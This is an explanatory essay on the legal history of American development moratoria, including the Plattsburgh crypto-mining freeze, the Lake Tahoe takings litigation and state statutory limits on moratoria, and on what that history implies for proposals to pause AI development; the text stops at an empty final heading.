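# What the legal history of temporary development moratoria implies for AI pause proposals

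## What is a development moratorium, and why compare an AI pause to one?

A development moratorium is a legal suspension of building, or of the permits that builders need, which a government presents as temporary. American towns, counties and states have used moratoria for about a century, usually to stop construction while officials write new rules on what people may build and where. An AI pause is a legal or agreed suspension of some part of AI development, such as training more capable models or building data centres for them. People who propose one often say, as towns do, that they want time to write rules. Development moratoria are a useful comparison because they have a long record of lawsuits, renewals and expiries.

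### One moratorium from start to finish

In March 2018, Plattsburgh, a city of about 20,000 people in upstate New York, suspended new cryptocurrency mining. Miners run banks of specialised computers around the clock to earn a currency such as Bitcoin. This takes a great deal of electricity, which was cheap in Plattsburgh because the city had a fixed allotment of 104 megawatts from a dam on the St Lawrence River. Industrial customers paid about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, Vice reported in *The City That Banned Bitcoin Mining*, against a US average of a little over 10. Whenever the city exceeded its allotment, it had to buy extra electricity at a premium and spread the cost across all customers. It did so in January and February 2018, when the winter was cold and two mining firms had grown. Mayor Colin Read estimated that mining used roughly 10 per cent of the city's electricity. A plastics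 manufacturer with nearly 500 workers told the council that its bill had gone up by $22,000.

The city's rules treated a mine like any other business. An operator needed an industrial building, a building permit and enough electrical capacity, and utility policy barred the city from refusing a connection. More firms were waiting, some asking for 20 or 30 megawatts each. Read told Vice that without limits the city "could use 100 megawatts in two months' time".

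On 15 March, about two weeks after Read proposed it, the council unanimously passed a moratorium of up to 18 months on new commercial mines. It was the first such moratorium in an American city, according to American City & County's *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium*, and carried fines of up to $1,000 a day. Existing mines could keep running but could not expand. The law's stated purpose was "to facilitate the adoption of land use and zoning" rules, electricity rules, or both (Fortune, 2018). The city's lawyer confirmed that the council could lift the moratorium early.

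Some people at the council meeting opposed the moratorium. The manager of an industrial park said the park had invested in space fitted out for cryptocurrency miners, and that a moratorium could stall the companies hoping to move in. Cristian Balan, who lectured on technology at the local university, thought the delay would drive the whole sector away. He told the council, "Eighteen months is a lifetime on the internet" (*Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining*, Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2018).

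The new rules came in two parts. On the day of the council's vote, the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity rates, approved Rider A, a special rate for customers with unusually dense loads (*Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications*, 2018). Under Rider A, as Read later explained it, the miners alone pay for power that the city buys above its allotment. In October 2018 the council passed a local law on safety and nuisance. The draft, which Crowdfund Insider described in *Plattsburgh, New York Common Councillors Propose Strict Safety Rules for Crypto Mining* (2018), required automatic fire suppression and sensitive smoke detectors, and had provisions on heat, nuisance and special permits.

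In December a councillor moved to end the moratorium because the October law had done what the freeze was meant to do. The council postponed the decision while it revised its noise rules, then lifted the nearly year-old freeze early in 2019 by 5 votes to 1 (WAMC, *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium*). The dissenter, Peter Ensel, worried that miners would use up power that a future employer might want (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Plattsburgh ends crypto-mining ban*, 2019).

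By the usual standards this went well, since the council wrote its rules and ended the freeze about six months early. But the freeze continued for several months after the October law passed, and the regulator had approved Rider A, the measure aimed most directly at residents' bills, within a day of the freeze starting. The new rules also weren't tested much. Ryan Brienza, a local miner who had waited out the year to expand, told WAMC that he expected no rush of newcomers because the price of Bitcoin had fallen so far.

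Plattsburgh has since proposed another moratorium. The City of Plattsburgh's *Public Hearing* (2026) sets out a draft law, introduced in August 2026, that would stop permits for large computing facilities, including those for AI, for twelve months. The council scheduled a hearing and vote on a moratorium for 15 October, as Bradley (2026) reported in *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium*. The August draft is a good example of how lawyers now write these laws. It opens with findings on why the existing zoning does not fit the new use, then lists the permits that officials may not issue. Owners facing extraordinary hardship can apply for relief. The draft also lists matters to study, from noise to the dismantling of disused sites, and sets an expiry date that the council may bring forward or extend. Under one clause, the city need not complete every study before the moratorium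 expires. The council would thus commit itself to an end date and to trying to write rules, without guaranteeing that they would be ready in time.

### Why towns freeze first and plan second

Councils write rules slowly and in public, and new rules usually spare whatever already exists. If a council lets building continue while it drafts stricter rules, anyone who hears about them has a reason to build before they take effect.

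In 2021, voters in Bar Harbor, a resort town in Maine, limited non-owner-occupied holiday rentals to 9 per cent of the town's housing units, but let owners who had already registered continue if they renewed each year. In the weeks before the cap took effect, the town received "quite a stream of folks" wanting to register, an assistant planner told Maine Public (2021). They were doing nothing improper, but each registration added to the stock of rentals that voters wanted to limit. The problem is worse with buildings, because a block of flats built before a restriction takes effect may stand for most of a century.

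Another argument for moratoria is fairness. Olson, Cruden and colleagues made this argument to the Supreme Court on behalf of the US government in *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, a case about a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe. Without a freeze, they argued, two neighbours could face quite different long-term restrictions merely because one applied slightly sooner. They added that officials can always get a similar result quietly by delaying applications, whereas a public moratorium is at least open and applies to everybody. They were advocating for the freeze, but they conceded that an owner who waits out a moratorium must then start the ordinary permit process, and in the meantime cannot know what the new rules will allow.

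Courts accepted quite early the argument for freezing development while a city prepares its plan. In Los Angeles in 1921, George Miller and others obtained a permit for a four-flat building on West Adams Street, where zoning then allowed it. The city's Board of Public Works soon revoked the permit because the council was considering a citywide zoning plan that would keep such buildings out of the district. The owners sued on 1 September. Five days later the council passed an emergency ordinance banning any building there for more than two families, and the city relied on that ordinance as its only defence.

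The California Supreme Court sided with the city. Justice Lennon (1925), in *Miller v. Board of Public Works of Los Angeles*, spent most of the opinion on whether a city may keep flats out of a residential district. Later courts cared about a few paragraphs near the end, where Lennon wrote that a plan for a whole city "cannot be made in a day" and that letting people who wanted to evade the plan build during "the period of its incubation" would defeat it. The owners objected that nobody could be sure the council would ever adopt the plan. Lennon answered that the court would presume the council was acting in good faith and was likely to do its duty, because the owners had not alleged otherwise.

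The decision relies heavily on that presumption, which the court never had to test. Lennon also didn't say how long an emergency ordinance could last. The ordinance was an unusual freeze because it applied the expected rule to one district early rather than halting everything. In *Silvera v. City of South Lake Tahoe*, a later California court nonetheless treated the decision as a landmark and described the ordinance as a way of preserving the status quo until a permanent plan was ready. Olson and colleagues list courts in Kentucky, Oklahoma, Virginia and Texas that upheld interim planning laws between 1928 and 1941. California's legislature put the core of the rule into statute in 1953.

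### The legal vocabulary

Los Angeles was using its *police power*, the general power of states, and of local governments under them, to regulate for health, safety and welfare. A typical use is keeping laundries and brickyards out of residential streets. Lennon called the power "elastic", able to grow as conditions change, so long as a city does not use it unreasonably or arbitrarily. An *interim ordinance* is a local law that imposes a moratorium while officials study and write permanent rules. San Jose passed one that required its building inspector to refuse any permit that conflicted with a zoning plan not yet adopted. The court in *Lima v. Woodruff* relied on the Los Angeles decision to reject an owner's objection to it.

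A *taking* is a government act that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows only if the owner receives just compensation. A state that seizes part of a farm for a road, for example, has to pay the farmer. In a *regulatory taking*, the government restricts the use of property without seizing or occupying it, as when a permanent ban on building leaves a seaside plot worthless. The idea goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court decision, in which Justice Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it goes "too far". Kahn, who was a lawyer for the Tahoe agency, argues in *Lake Tahoe Clarity and Takings Jurisprudence* that courts have applied that phrase inconsistently ever since.

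A *vested right* is a right to finish a project under the old rules, which an owner gains by reaching a stage that state law defines. Olson and colleagues explain that in California and Nevada, an owner ordinarily needs a permit and must have spent substantially in reliance on it. A builder with a permit and a half-finished building can therefore continue, while one with only drawings must wait. Miller had briefly held a permit, but the opinion doesn't mention any spending in reliance on it.

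Councils can exempt projects that vested rights would not protect. Orangetown, New York, passed a data centre moratorium in August 2026 that exempted a company's second data centre because the plans were already before the planning board, as Guerra (2026) reported in *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*. In California or Nevada, an application at that stage would not ordinarily give the owner a vested right. Residents were unhappy with the exemption, as the headline suggests.

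### Fixed terms, conditions and permanent bans

A *fixed-term pause* ends on a date set in advance unless the government renews it. In 2025, Dagsboro, Delaware, stopped accepting new developments for a year while it discussed its zoning code, infrastructure and revenue. Officials voted not to extend the moratorium when it expired on 21 April 2026, WBOC reported, and the town began taking applications again.

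A *condition-based pause* ends only when a stated event occurs. For example, the Tahoe agency's freeze, which began in August 1981, stopped most building on fragile land until the agency had completed a new regional plan. The agency had twelve months for the last stage of that work and took twenty. A condition-based pause can continue for as long as officials are late, while a fixed-term pause can expire before they have written the rules. Plattsburgh's 2018 law combined the two designs by limiting its moratorium to 18 months and allowing it to end sooner if the city solved its problem.

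A council can also renew a moratorium instead of letting it expire. Bar Harbor's attorney has described a moratorium as "essentially a pause on development", a phrase the Bangor Daily News (2025) repeated in its report on the town's latest freeze on new hotels and other lodging. The council had already passed two 60-day emergency moratoria, and it followed them with a 180-day one. Lawyers call such a series, in which each short moratorium renews the one before, a *rolling moratorium*. North Tonawanda, New York, extended a moratorium by a year in June 2026 while it looked into a plan to turn a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data centre, according to *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns* (Kassahun, 2026).

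A moratorium is a different kind of decision from a permanent ban, though newspapers often call it a "ban", as several did in Plattsburgh. Western Massachusetts has both. Holyoke banned AI data centres outright in June 2026, after weeks of opposition to a 20-megawatt proposal beside the Connecticut River (Gelinas, 2026, *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*). Shutesbury also has a ban, while Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield chose moratoria. Northampton's council set up a study committee, and the planning board then backed a one-year moratorium (Cammalleri, 2026, *Northampton data center moratorium*).

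To a developer, a ban and a moratorium may look identical for the first few months. But Holyoke has to argue that AI data centres do not belong there, whereas a town with a moratorium need only argue that it does not know yet and is trying to find out. That is easier to argue, which is why some judges distrust it. In the Tahoe litigation, five appeals judges warned that agencies might "enact one moratorium after another, perhaps indefinitely" if they never had to pay compensation. Olson and colleagues replied that courts could deal with abuses case by case.

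### The comparison with an AI pause

Proposals for an AI pause, some already drafted as bills, resemble development moratoria in several ways. Their supporters, like Plattsburgh's mayor, say that a technology has arrived faster than anyone could write rules for it, and that the rules will be worth little if it is already built. A pause would affect people who have already spent money, as Plattsburgh's did the owners of the industrial park, though the sums in AI are much larger. Announcing a pause would give companies a reason to start training runs or begin construction before the deadline. Anyone asked to accept a pause so that rules can be written will also want to know what happens if nobody finishes them.

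Only part of the history of development moratoria would be legally binding in a dispute over an AI pause. A town or state that suspends permits for data centres has imposed an ordinary development moratorium, and judges will apply the existing moratorium cases to it. If an AI company claims compensation for a taking, every American court must follow the Supreme Court's takings decisions, although judges would still have to work out how rules made for land apply to chips and trained models. *Miller* concerns a Californian city's power to zone, and a federal court reviewing an act of Congress would not have to follow it. No precedent governs the practical questions, such as whether officials finish their rules on time and then let the freeze lapse. On these questions, past moratoria are only evidence of what governments tend to do.

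## When must a government pay for a temporary ban?

An American government can usually ban building temporarily without paying the owners. The Supreme Court has never set a number of months after which a government must pay. Judges weigh the circumstances in most cases and order compensation automatically only for a few extreme kinds of restriction. The main rules come from four Supreme Court decisions between 1978 and 2002, the last about the freeze at Lake Tahoe.

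### The rules before Tahoe

The Penn Central Transportation Company owned Grand Central Terminal in New York and wanted to put an office building on top of it. The city had made the station a protected landmark and rejected two designs. The company sued, arguing that the city had taken the airspace above the station, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for the city.

Courts still use the test from that decision, the *Penn Central test*. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, Judge Reinhardt (2000) explains that a court weighs the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upsets "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. Economic impact may mean a fall in market value, or whether a business can still operate. Expectations are what the owner could reasonably have counted on. When courts consider the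 action's character, a physical invasion of the land counts heavily against the government, while a general programme for the public good counts in its favour. None of the factors has a set weight, and courts have upheld rules that caused very large losses. Reinhardt cites two zoning laws that were not takings, though one cut a property's value by 75 per cent and the other cut a property's value from $2 million to $100,000.

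The company also lost on how to define its property. If the airspace counted as separate property, the city had taken all of it. The Court instead looked at "the parcel as a whole", meaning the city block with a working station on it, and the company had lost only one possible use of that. Lawyers call this the denominator problem, because a loss is measured as a fraction of the owner's property, and the owner and the government disagree about which property to count.

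The next decision, in 1987, was about whether a government must pay for a taking after it withdraws the restriction. The First English Evangelical Lutheran Church had a retreat in the mountains above Glendale, California. A forest fire stripped the area in 1977, a flood then destroyed the buildings, and Los Angeles County banned construction on the flood plain. California's courts would not award damages for the period before a court struck down such a ban. The Supreme Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Property owners win new protection in land-taking case*. If a regulation takes property, the government owes compensation for the time the regulation was in force, even if the government later repeals it. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that temporary takings that deny an owner all use of land are "not different in kind from permanent takings", as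 quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In L.A. Case, Justices Order Payment for New Land Use Curbs*.

In the ruling, the justices assumed that the county's ban was a taking and decided only what would follow from that. They set aside "normal delays" in obtaining permits and zoning changes as a different question. Early newspaper accounts called the ruling a blockbuster, but Green (1987), in *Temporary Damages for a Regulatory "Taking"*, a bulletin for local governments in North Carolina, was closer to the truth in calling it "little more than a squib". When the case went back to California, the state's courts found no taking, as Justice Stevens (2002) later pointed out in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. The temporary restriction had lasted more than six years by the time the state's courts ruled.

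In 1986, David Lucas paid $975,000 for two residential lots on a South Carolina barrier island, intending to build houses like those next door. Two years later the state barred him from building any permanent habitable structure there, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). The trial court found that the ban had made the lots valueless and awarded him about $1.23 million. The Supreme Court held that a regulation which denies an owner all economically beneficial use of land is a *categorical taking*. The government must pay for such a taking, without the court weighing the circumstances, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already ruled out the use.

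The rule is narrow, since it does not cover an owner whose land loses 95 per cent of its value. Justice Scalia accepted in a footnote to *Lucas* that this was harsh. Such an owner may recover nothing, he wrote, while one whose land is taken for a highway recovers in full.

The Tahoe owners based their argument on the last two decisions combined. Under *Lucas*, a ban on all economic use is a taking, and under *First English*, a government has to pay for a taking even if it was temporary. The owners argued that any moratorium that stops all use of a lot is therefore a taking from its first day, and that the government owes compensation for as long as the moratorium lasts.

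### Nearly six years at Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe is unusually clear because its water has historically contained little nitrogen or phosphorus, which algae need. Roads and buildings stop the ground from absorbing rain and snowmelt, so more water runs downhill and carries soil and nutrients into the lake. The problem is worst on steep land. Land beside streams normally filters the runoff until someone paves it. In the trial court's decision in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, Judge Reed (1999) found that the lake was losing at least a foot of clarity a year. If it turned green, it might need more than 700 years to recover.

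California and Nevada created the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency in 1969. Its 1972 rules graded land by how fragile it was but allowed so many exceptions that home construction continued. In 1980 the states and Congress rewrote the agency's charter, giving the agency 18 months to set environmental standards and another 12 months to adopt a regional plan.

The agency soon concluded that it could not meet those deadlines. Its first moratorium, Ordinance 81-5, took effect on 24 August 1981 and was to last until the plan was ready. It banned new houses on streamside land in both states and on steep land in California, but owners of steep land in Nevada could still apply for permits. The agency adopted the standards about two months late. In August 1983 it still had no plan and worried that it had lost the power to issue permits, so it passed Resolution 83-21, which suspended all permitting for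 90 days.

The freeze continued after the 90 days ended in November. According to Reed, the agency's staff told its board that they would keep observing the moratorium unless the board ordered otherwise, and the board did nothing. The agency adopted its plan on 26 April 1984, 32 months after the first freeze began.

California sued the same day because it thought the plan was too lenient, and an environmental group sued the next day. On 1 May, a federal judge barred the agency from issuing permits or even accepting applications. His order became an injunction in June and remained in force until the agency adopted a revised plan in 1987. By then, the owners had waited nearly six years. Stevens noted that even the 1987 plan prohibited new construction on sensitive land.

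About 450 owners took part in the lawsuit. Most had bought a vacant lot before 1980, planning to eventually build a retirement, holiday or permanent home there. The owners filed in 1984 and went to trial in December 1998.

### What the lower courts decided

Reed ruled against the owners under the Penn Central test. An appraiser had testified that people at Tahoe held a lot for an average of 25 years before building on it, so a six-year delay did not upset the average buyer's plans. The owners had agreed not to present evidence about individual lots, and without it Reed could not tell how much any of them had lost. He also thought the freeze was a direct and reasonable response to the damage to the lake.

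But he ruled for them under *Lucas*. The two sides had argued over whether owners could still use their lots for things such as treehouses, dog runs and pumpkin patches. Reed decided that no competitive market existed for land with such limited uses, so the owners had lost all economically viable use while the freeze lasted. The agency replied that a ban planned as temporary from the start is different from one that a court or legislature later ends. Reed took this argument seriously, and several courts had accepted it, but he predicted that the Supreme Court would not. He added that the Tahoe measures were a poor test of the argument because neither had a firm end date.

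The appeals court reversed him on *Lucas*. Reinhardt reasoned that the use of land extends into the future, and that 32 months is a small part of its useful life. The lots kept most of their future use, which had substantial value even during the freeze. Both courts held that the agency was not liable for the years after April 1984, because the injunction, rather than the agency, had stopped building in that period.

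The owners did not appeal Reed's ruling under the Penn Central test, and they told the appeals court that they were not relying on that test. They were also bringing a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written without looking at its effect on any particular person. They could therefore win only if the Supreme Court agreed that every freeze of this kind is a taking.

### The majority's argument

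The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the agency on 23 April 2002. Stevens began with the difference between seizing property and restricting its use. Restrictions are far more common, and most affect property values, often in ways nobody foresaw. He wrote that few governments could afford to regulate if every restriction required automatic payment, as seizures do.

The Tahoe owners wanted the Court to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, all of which the agency had taken. Stevens thought this circular, because the owners were using the restriction itself to define the property. By the same method, a two-week wait for a permit would be a total taking of two weeks of property. The Court had refused to divide Penn Central's block into separate pieces, and Stevens applied the same reasoning to time. A parcel has boundaries in space and a duration, and a court must consider both. He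 concluded that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, since "the property will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted".

Stevens's remaining, practical argument was that a duty to pay for every delay would "render routine government processes prohibitively expensive or encourage hasty decision-making" (quoted in the planning newsletter CP&DR). Officials would rush their plans or give up moratoria, and owners would race to build. Owners had done so at Tahoe, where Reed found a glut of construction just before the 1980 changes. Stevens also thought that slower planning was fairer to people who were not well organised, although the owners in this case had an association that had attended every hearing on the plan.

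Stevens also considered exempting ordinary permit delays and making governments pay only for moratoria. But a permit can also take more than a year, and a federal court had found no taking in a 16-month wait. Such a rule would also penalise an agency for announcing a freeze when it could have quietly delayed every application. Stevens then considered requiring payment for any delay of more than a year. He agreed that a moratorium of that length may deserve "special skepticism", but Reed had found that 32 months was not an unreasonable time to write this particular plan, so the Court could not find every delay of over a year unacceptable. Stevens left fixed limits to state legislatures, several of which had already set them.

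After the decision, a government may still have to pay for a temporary ban. Stevens wrote that the agency might well have taken the Tahoe lots under the Penn Central test, but the owners had given up that argument. He also did not decide whether a series of rolling moratoria could amount to a taking, because the owners had raised that question when they asked the Court to hear the case and the Court had not agreed to review it.

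### The dissents and the majority's answers

Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, accepted that people buy land knowing that permits and zoning changes take time, so ordinary delays take nothing from them. But he did not think the Tahoe freeze was an ordinary delay, because it banned all economic use for nearly six years, which he wrote "bears no resemblance to the short-term nature of traditional moratoria". Typical moratoria stop one kind of development, such as fast-food restaurants, and leave the owner other uses, and state laws often end them within two years.

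The majority counted only 32 months. Rehnquist also counted the injunction, because the judge had blocked the 1984 plan partly for breaching the agency's own 1982 environmental standards. Stevens answered that the owners had not contested the ruling on the injunction in their main briefs and that the Court had not agreed to review it. His answer is fair on procedure, but some owners still could not build from 1981 to 1987.

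Rehnquist's best argument compared the case with *Lucas*. South Carolina's supposedly permanent ban had lasted less than two years, because the state changed the law in 1990 to allow special permits. The Court still treated that ban as a taking, but it declined to treat a "temporary" ban of nearly six years the same way. Rehnquist argued that if so much depends on the label, governments will call every ban temporary. The Institute for Justice (2002), a law firm that had filed a brief in the case, complained on the day of the ruling that officials could use "procedural maneuvers" to stop people building homes.

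He also compared the freeze to a lease. If the agency had leased the lots for six years and kept them empty to protect the lake, it would have had to pay, as the federal government did when it took over leases during the Second World War. Owners under the freeze were in much the same position but received no rent. Justice Thomas, writing separately, called the promise that the land's value would return "cold comfort". He argued that future value should affect how much the government owes, not whether it owes anything.

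Stevens asked why the limit should be six years and not "10 days, 10 months, or 10 years". Rehnquist replied that he was not proposing a limit. Six years was how long this ban had lasted, and it was far longer than any state's law allowed. The majority answered the lease argument by saying that occupying land is different from restricting its use. Reinhardt had found a wartime example that supported this distinction. The government ordered gold mines to stop operating but did not take possession of them, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that this was not a taking.

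Reinhardt also answered *Lucas* more fully. Buyers price land by what they expect to do with it later. A permanent ban destroys that value as soon as it passes, even if the legislature later repeals it, whereas a temporary ban leaves most of the value in place. The difference therefore depends on what buyers expect when the ban begins rather than on how long it actually lasts.

This makes sense, but only if buyers believe the ban will end. The Tahoe freeze had no firm end date and overran its schedule. The evidence about what buyers believed is mixed. Reed found no competitive market for the lots, but Stevens noted that the US Forest Service bought several hundred of them during the freeze, at average prices between about $19,000 and $41,000. Since the 1987 plan also prohibited construction on sensitive land, some of the value that was supposed to return when the freeze ended may never have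 returned.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a plot would be worth $1 million if it could be built on today, but it earns nothing while a ban lasts, and investors could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere. If the ban lasts *t* more years and the plot will still be worth $1 million when it ends, the plot's value today is $1 million divided by 1.08 to the power *t*.

| Length of the ban | Value today | Loss |
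|---|---|---|
| 32 months | $814,000 | 19% |
| 6 years | $630,000 | 37% |
| 10 years | $463,000 | 54% |

The majority would look at the land that remains. An owner who loses 19 per cent has lost much less than the owners in the zoning cases that Reinhardt cited, who received no compensation. Even a ten-year ban would not come close to a total loss. At this discount rate, a ban would have to last about 39 years to remove 95 per cent of the value, and a 95 per cent loss would still fall outside *Lucas*. No ban with an end date reaches 100 per cent in this calculation. Reinhardt accepted that a moratorium designed to last long enough to eliminate all present value might be a categorical taking, but he doubted that anyone would ever design one.

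The dissenters would look only at the six years. The right to use this plot for that time is worth $370,000, and the owner has lost all of it. That loss is 37 per cent of the plot's value, but the full value of a six-year lease. Rehnquist would ask why a few hundred people should each bear such a cost to keep a lake clear for everyone, a question that can't be settled by arithmetic. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to measure the loss against the value of the whole plot or of the six years alone.

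The figures would be a starting point under the Penn Central test. An owner who had architects ready to begin in 1981 could claim the full loss, while one who planned to wait 25 years, like the average buyer in Reed's findings, might have lost nothing. The figures also hold only if everyone knows when the ban will end. If buyers had seen an even chance that the 32-month ban would become permanent and leave the plot worthless, they would have paid about $407,000 instead of $814,000. Uncertainty about the ban's end could therefore cost an owner more than the delay itself.

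### Later decisions

In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether temporary flooding could be a taking. The US Army Corps of Engineers had changed how it released water from a dam, which repeatedly flooded a state wildlife area between 1993 and 2000 and killed much of its timber. A federal appeals court held that temporary flooding could not be a taking. The justices unanimously reversed that ruling and told courts to consider how long an interference lasts, how severe it is, whether the government could foresee it, the character of the land and the owner's expectations. Stevens had refused to make every temporary ban a taking, but under this decision governments cannot escape liability just by showing that an interference was temporary.

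*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) addressed how much land to count in the denominator. A family owned two adjoining lots on the St Croix River, and local rules prevented them from selling one by itself. They wanted the Court to consider that lot alone. By 5 votes to 3, the Court treated the two lots as one property, which had lost less than a tenth of its value. It told judges to consider how state and local law treats the land, the land's physical features, and how the restriction affects the value of the rest of the owner's holding. The case did not involve a moratorium, but it made it harder for owners to win by choosing a small denominator.

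The Court has been more generous to owners when someone physically enters their land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The short duration affected only how much the state owed. This gives owners a reason to describe a temporary measure as an occupation. Landlords in Los Angeles made that argument against the city's pandemic eviction moratorium because it kept tenants on their property. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case in June 2025, with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting.

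An owner who is waiting for a building permit can't easily make that argument, because nobody has entered the land. The owner is left with the Penn Central test, which in CP&DR's view "virtually always favors government interests".

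## How long may a moratorium lawfully last?

The tightest limits on a moratorium's length come from state statutes rather than the US Constitution. The Supreme Court accepted a 32-month moratorium at Lake Tahoe, but several state legislatures set shorter limits for their towns and counties. A landowner who cannot win compensation may therefore still defeat a moratorium by showing that it has exceeded the statutory limit. Where no statute sets a limit, judges ask whether the delay is reasonable, and they have reached opposite conclusions about moratoria of almost the same length.

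### California's two-year limit

Section 65858 of California's Government Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, lets a city council or county board adopt an interim ordinance without following the usual procedure for a zoning change. The ordinance may ban any use that might conflict with a plan the council or board is considering or studying, or intends to study "within a reasonable time". Four-fifths of the members must vote for the ban, so two opponents can block it on a five-member council.

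The ordinance lapses after 45 days unless the council extends it. Each extension requires public notice, a hearing and another four-fifths vote. A council that passed the original ordinance without a hearing can extend it for ten months and 15 days, and later for one more year. A council that gave notice and held a hearing before the original vote can instead extend it once, for 22 months and 15 days. Either way, the moratorium can last at most two years. Some California counties are now applying this limit to data centre moratoria.

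The council must also make two findings: that residents' health, safety or welfare faces "a current and immediate threat", and that approving more permits would create it. An ordinance without these findings is invalid, as the California Attorney General (2023) reminded local officials in a letter on housing projects. Courts also check whether the facts support the findings. Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, stopped processing applications for new charter schools because it had received numerous inquiries and requests. In 2019 an appeals court held that inquiries were not a current and immediate threat, according to Perkins Coie's *Possibility of Further Applications for New Charter Schools*. It is therefore risky for a California council to impose a moratorium merely because it expects a rush of applications.

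It is even harder to extend a moratorium that blocks projects in which multifamily housing makes up at least a third of the floor area. The council needs substantial evidence of a specific, quantifiable harm to health or safety, measured against written standards that already existed. It must also find that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

Ten days before the ordinance or any extension expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. The section sets no penalty for an unconvincing report. The two-year limit does more to make councils finish, because any later interim ordinance covering the same property ends automatically when the original does. The council may start again only if a different event or set of circumstances has created a new threat, and what counts as different is open to argument. In *Bank of the Orient v. Town of Tiburon*,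 the town argued that the section did not apply to a moratorium passed by voters in an initiative, but it lost at trial and on appeal.

### Limits in other states

Other legislatures have made quite different choices. The table leaves out Oregon's separate rules for shortages of public facilities, such as water or sewers.

| State | First term | Extensions | Maximum | What the government must show to renew |
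|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 10½ months, then 1 year; or 22½ months at once | 2 years | A current and immediate threat; four-fifths vote after a hearing |
| Minnesota, cities and towns | 1 year | Up to 120 days after a late outside review or legally required process; or up to 1 year if there was no comprehensive plan | 2½ years in most cases | That one of these conditions applies, after a hearing |
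| Minnesota, counties | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | No separate test |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | 6 months each | None | Findings of fact, after a hearing |
| Oregon | 120 days | Up to 6 months each | None | That the problem persists and the government is making reasonable progress, after a hearing |
| New Jersey | 6 months, for health dangers only | None | 6 months | Not renewable |

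Minnesota requires local governments to have a reason to expect new rules before they freeze development. *Minnesota Statutes 2023* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2023) allows a city or town to act if it has a study under way or authorised, has held or scheduled a hearing on its plans, or annexes land that has no plan. Counties have more freedom because *Interim Zoning* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) lets them act if they intend in good faith to begin studies within a reasonable time.

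Minnesota's cities used to have similar freedom over extensions. An earlier version of the statute let them add whatever periods they "may deem appropriate", up to 18 months in total. An act of 2004 replaced that discretion with a short list of reasons, which does not include delays by the city's own planners. If a legally required review by a state, federal or metropolitan agency is unfinished, or another legally required process is still running, a city can extend the freeze until up to 120 days after the review or process ends. A city that had no comprehensive plan when the freeze began can extend it by up to another year.

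Washington relies on procedure to limit moratoria. A council that passes a moratorium without a hearing must hold one within 60 days. The moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the council draws up a work plan for its studies. The Washington State Legislature allows renewal for "one or more six-month periods" if the council holds a hearing and makes findings of fact each time. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for the state's local governments, also describes repeated renewals and mentions no final limit. The statute therefore requires a council to justify each renewal in public but, on paper, lets it renew indefinitely.

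Oregon comes closest to making progress the test of how long a moratorium may last. A city or county must have a work plan and timetable before it can declare a moratorium of this type, according to LegalFix's copy of the statute. To extend the moratorium, it must adopt written findings that the problem still exists and that "reasonable progress is being made" on it, according to Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*. It must also give the state's planning department 14 days' notice of the hearing on the extension. If the reason for the moratorium is a shortage of public facilities, *ORS § 197.530* gives the local government 60 days to adopt a programme to correct the shortage. The moratorium can then last six months from the programme's adoption, and it can be extended on the same kinds of findings.

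Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals, a specialist tribunal, hears challenges to moratoria in the state. Summaries of its decisions published by the State of Oregon include a 1997 case in which the board held that it could strike down an improperly extended moratorium. An owner challenging the original moratorium must appeal within 21 days of its becoming final. In 1999 the board decided that a city had imposed a moratorium by refusing to consider annexation requests until it had updated its inventory of buildable land, so officials cannot avoid the rules by holding back applications under another name.

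New Jersey once had a rule much like California's. Its 1975 law banned moratoria for preparing plans but let towns adopt interim zoning for a year, with a second year if they showed good cause and diligence, according to the law firm Archer. In 1985 the legislature removed that option. A town can now impose a moratorium only if a qualified health professional states in writing that there is "a clear imminent danger to the health of the inhabitants", and only for up to six months, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (2026). In *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor*, a New Jersey court said that towns must meet a "strict necessity test", although judges normally defer to them on land use. Plattsburgh's cryptocurrency moratorium would almost certainly have been unlawful in New Jersey because it was about electricity bills and zoning.

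A 32-month freeze like Tahoe's would exceed the limits in California and New Jersey, and in most cases Minnesota's, but a council in Washington or Oregon might be able to justify it. A fixed maximum is easy to enforce, but if a council needs 32 months to write a good plan, the moratorium will expire before the plan is finished. Oregon avoids that problem by making the length depend on whether the council is making progress, though the council itself judges that unless an owner appeals.

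All these limits apply to local governments. They would bind a county that froze data centres, but a state legislature could enact a longer freeze by statute, and none of them binds Congress. A state or federal AI pause would have only the limits its drafters included and those courts infer from constitutions.

### Two freezes of about five years

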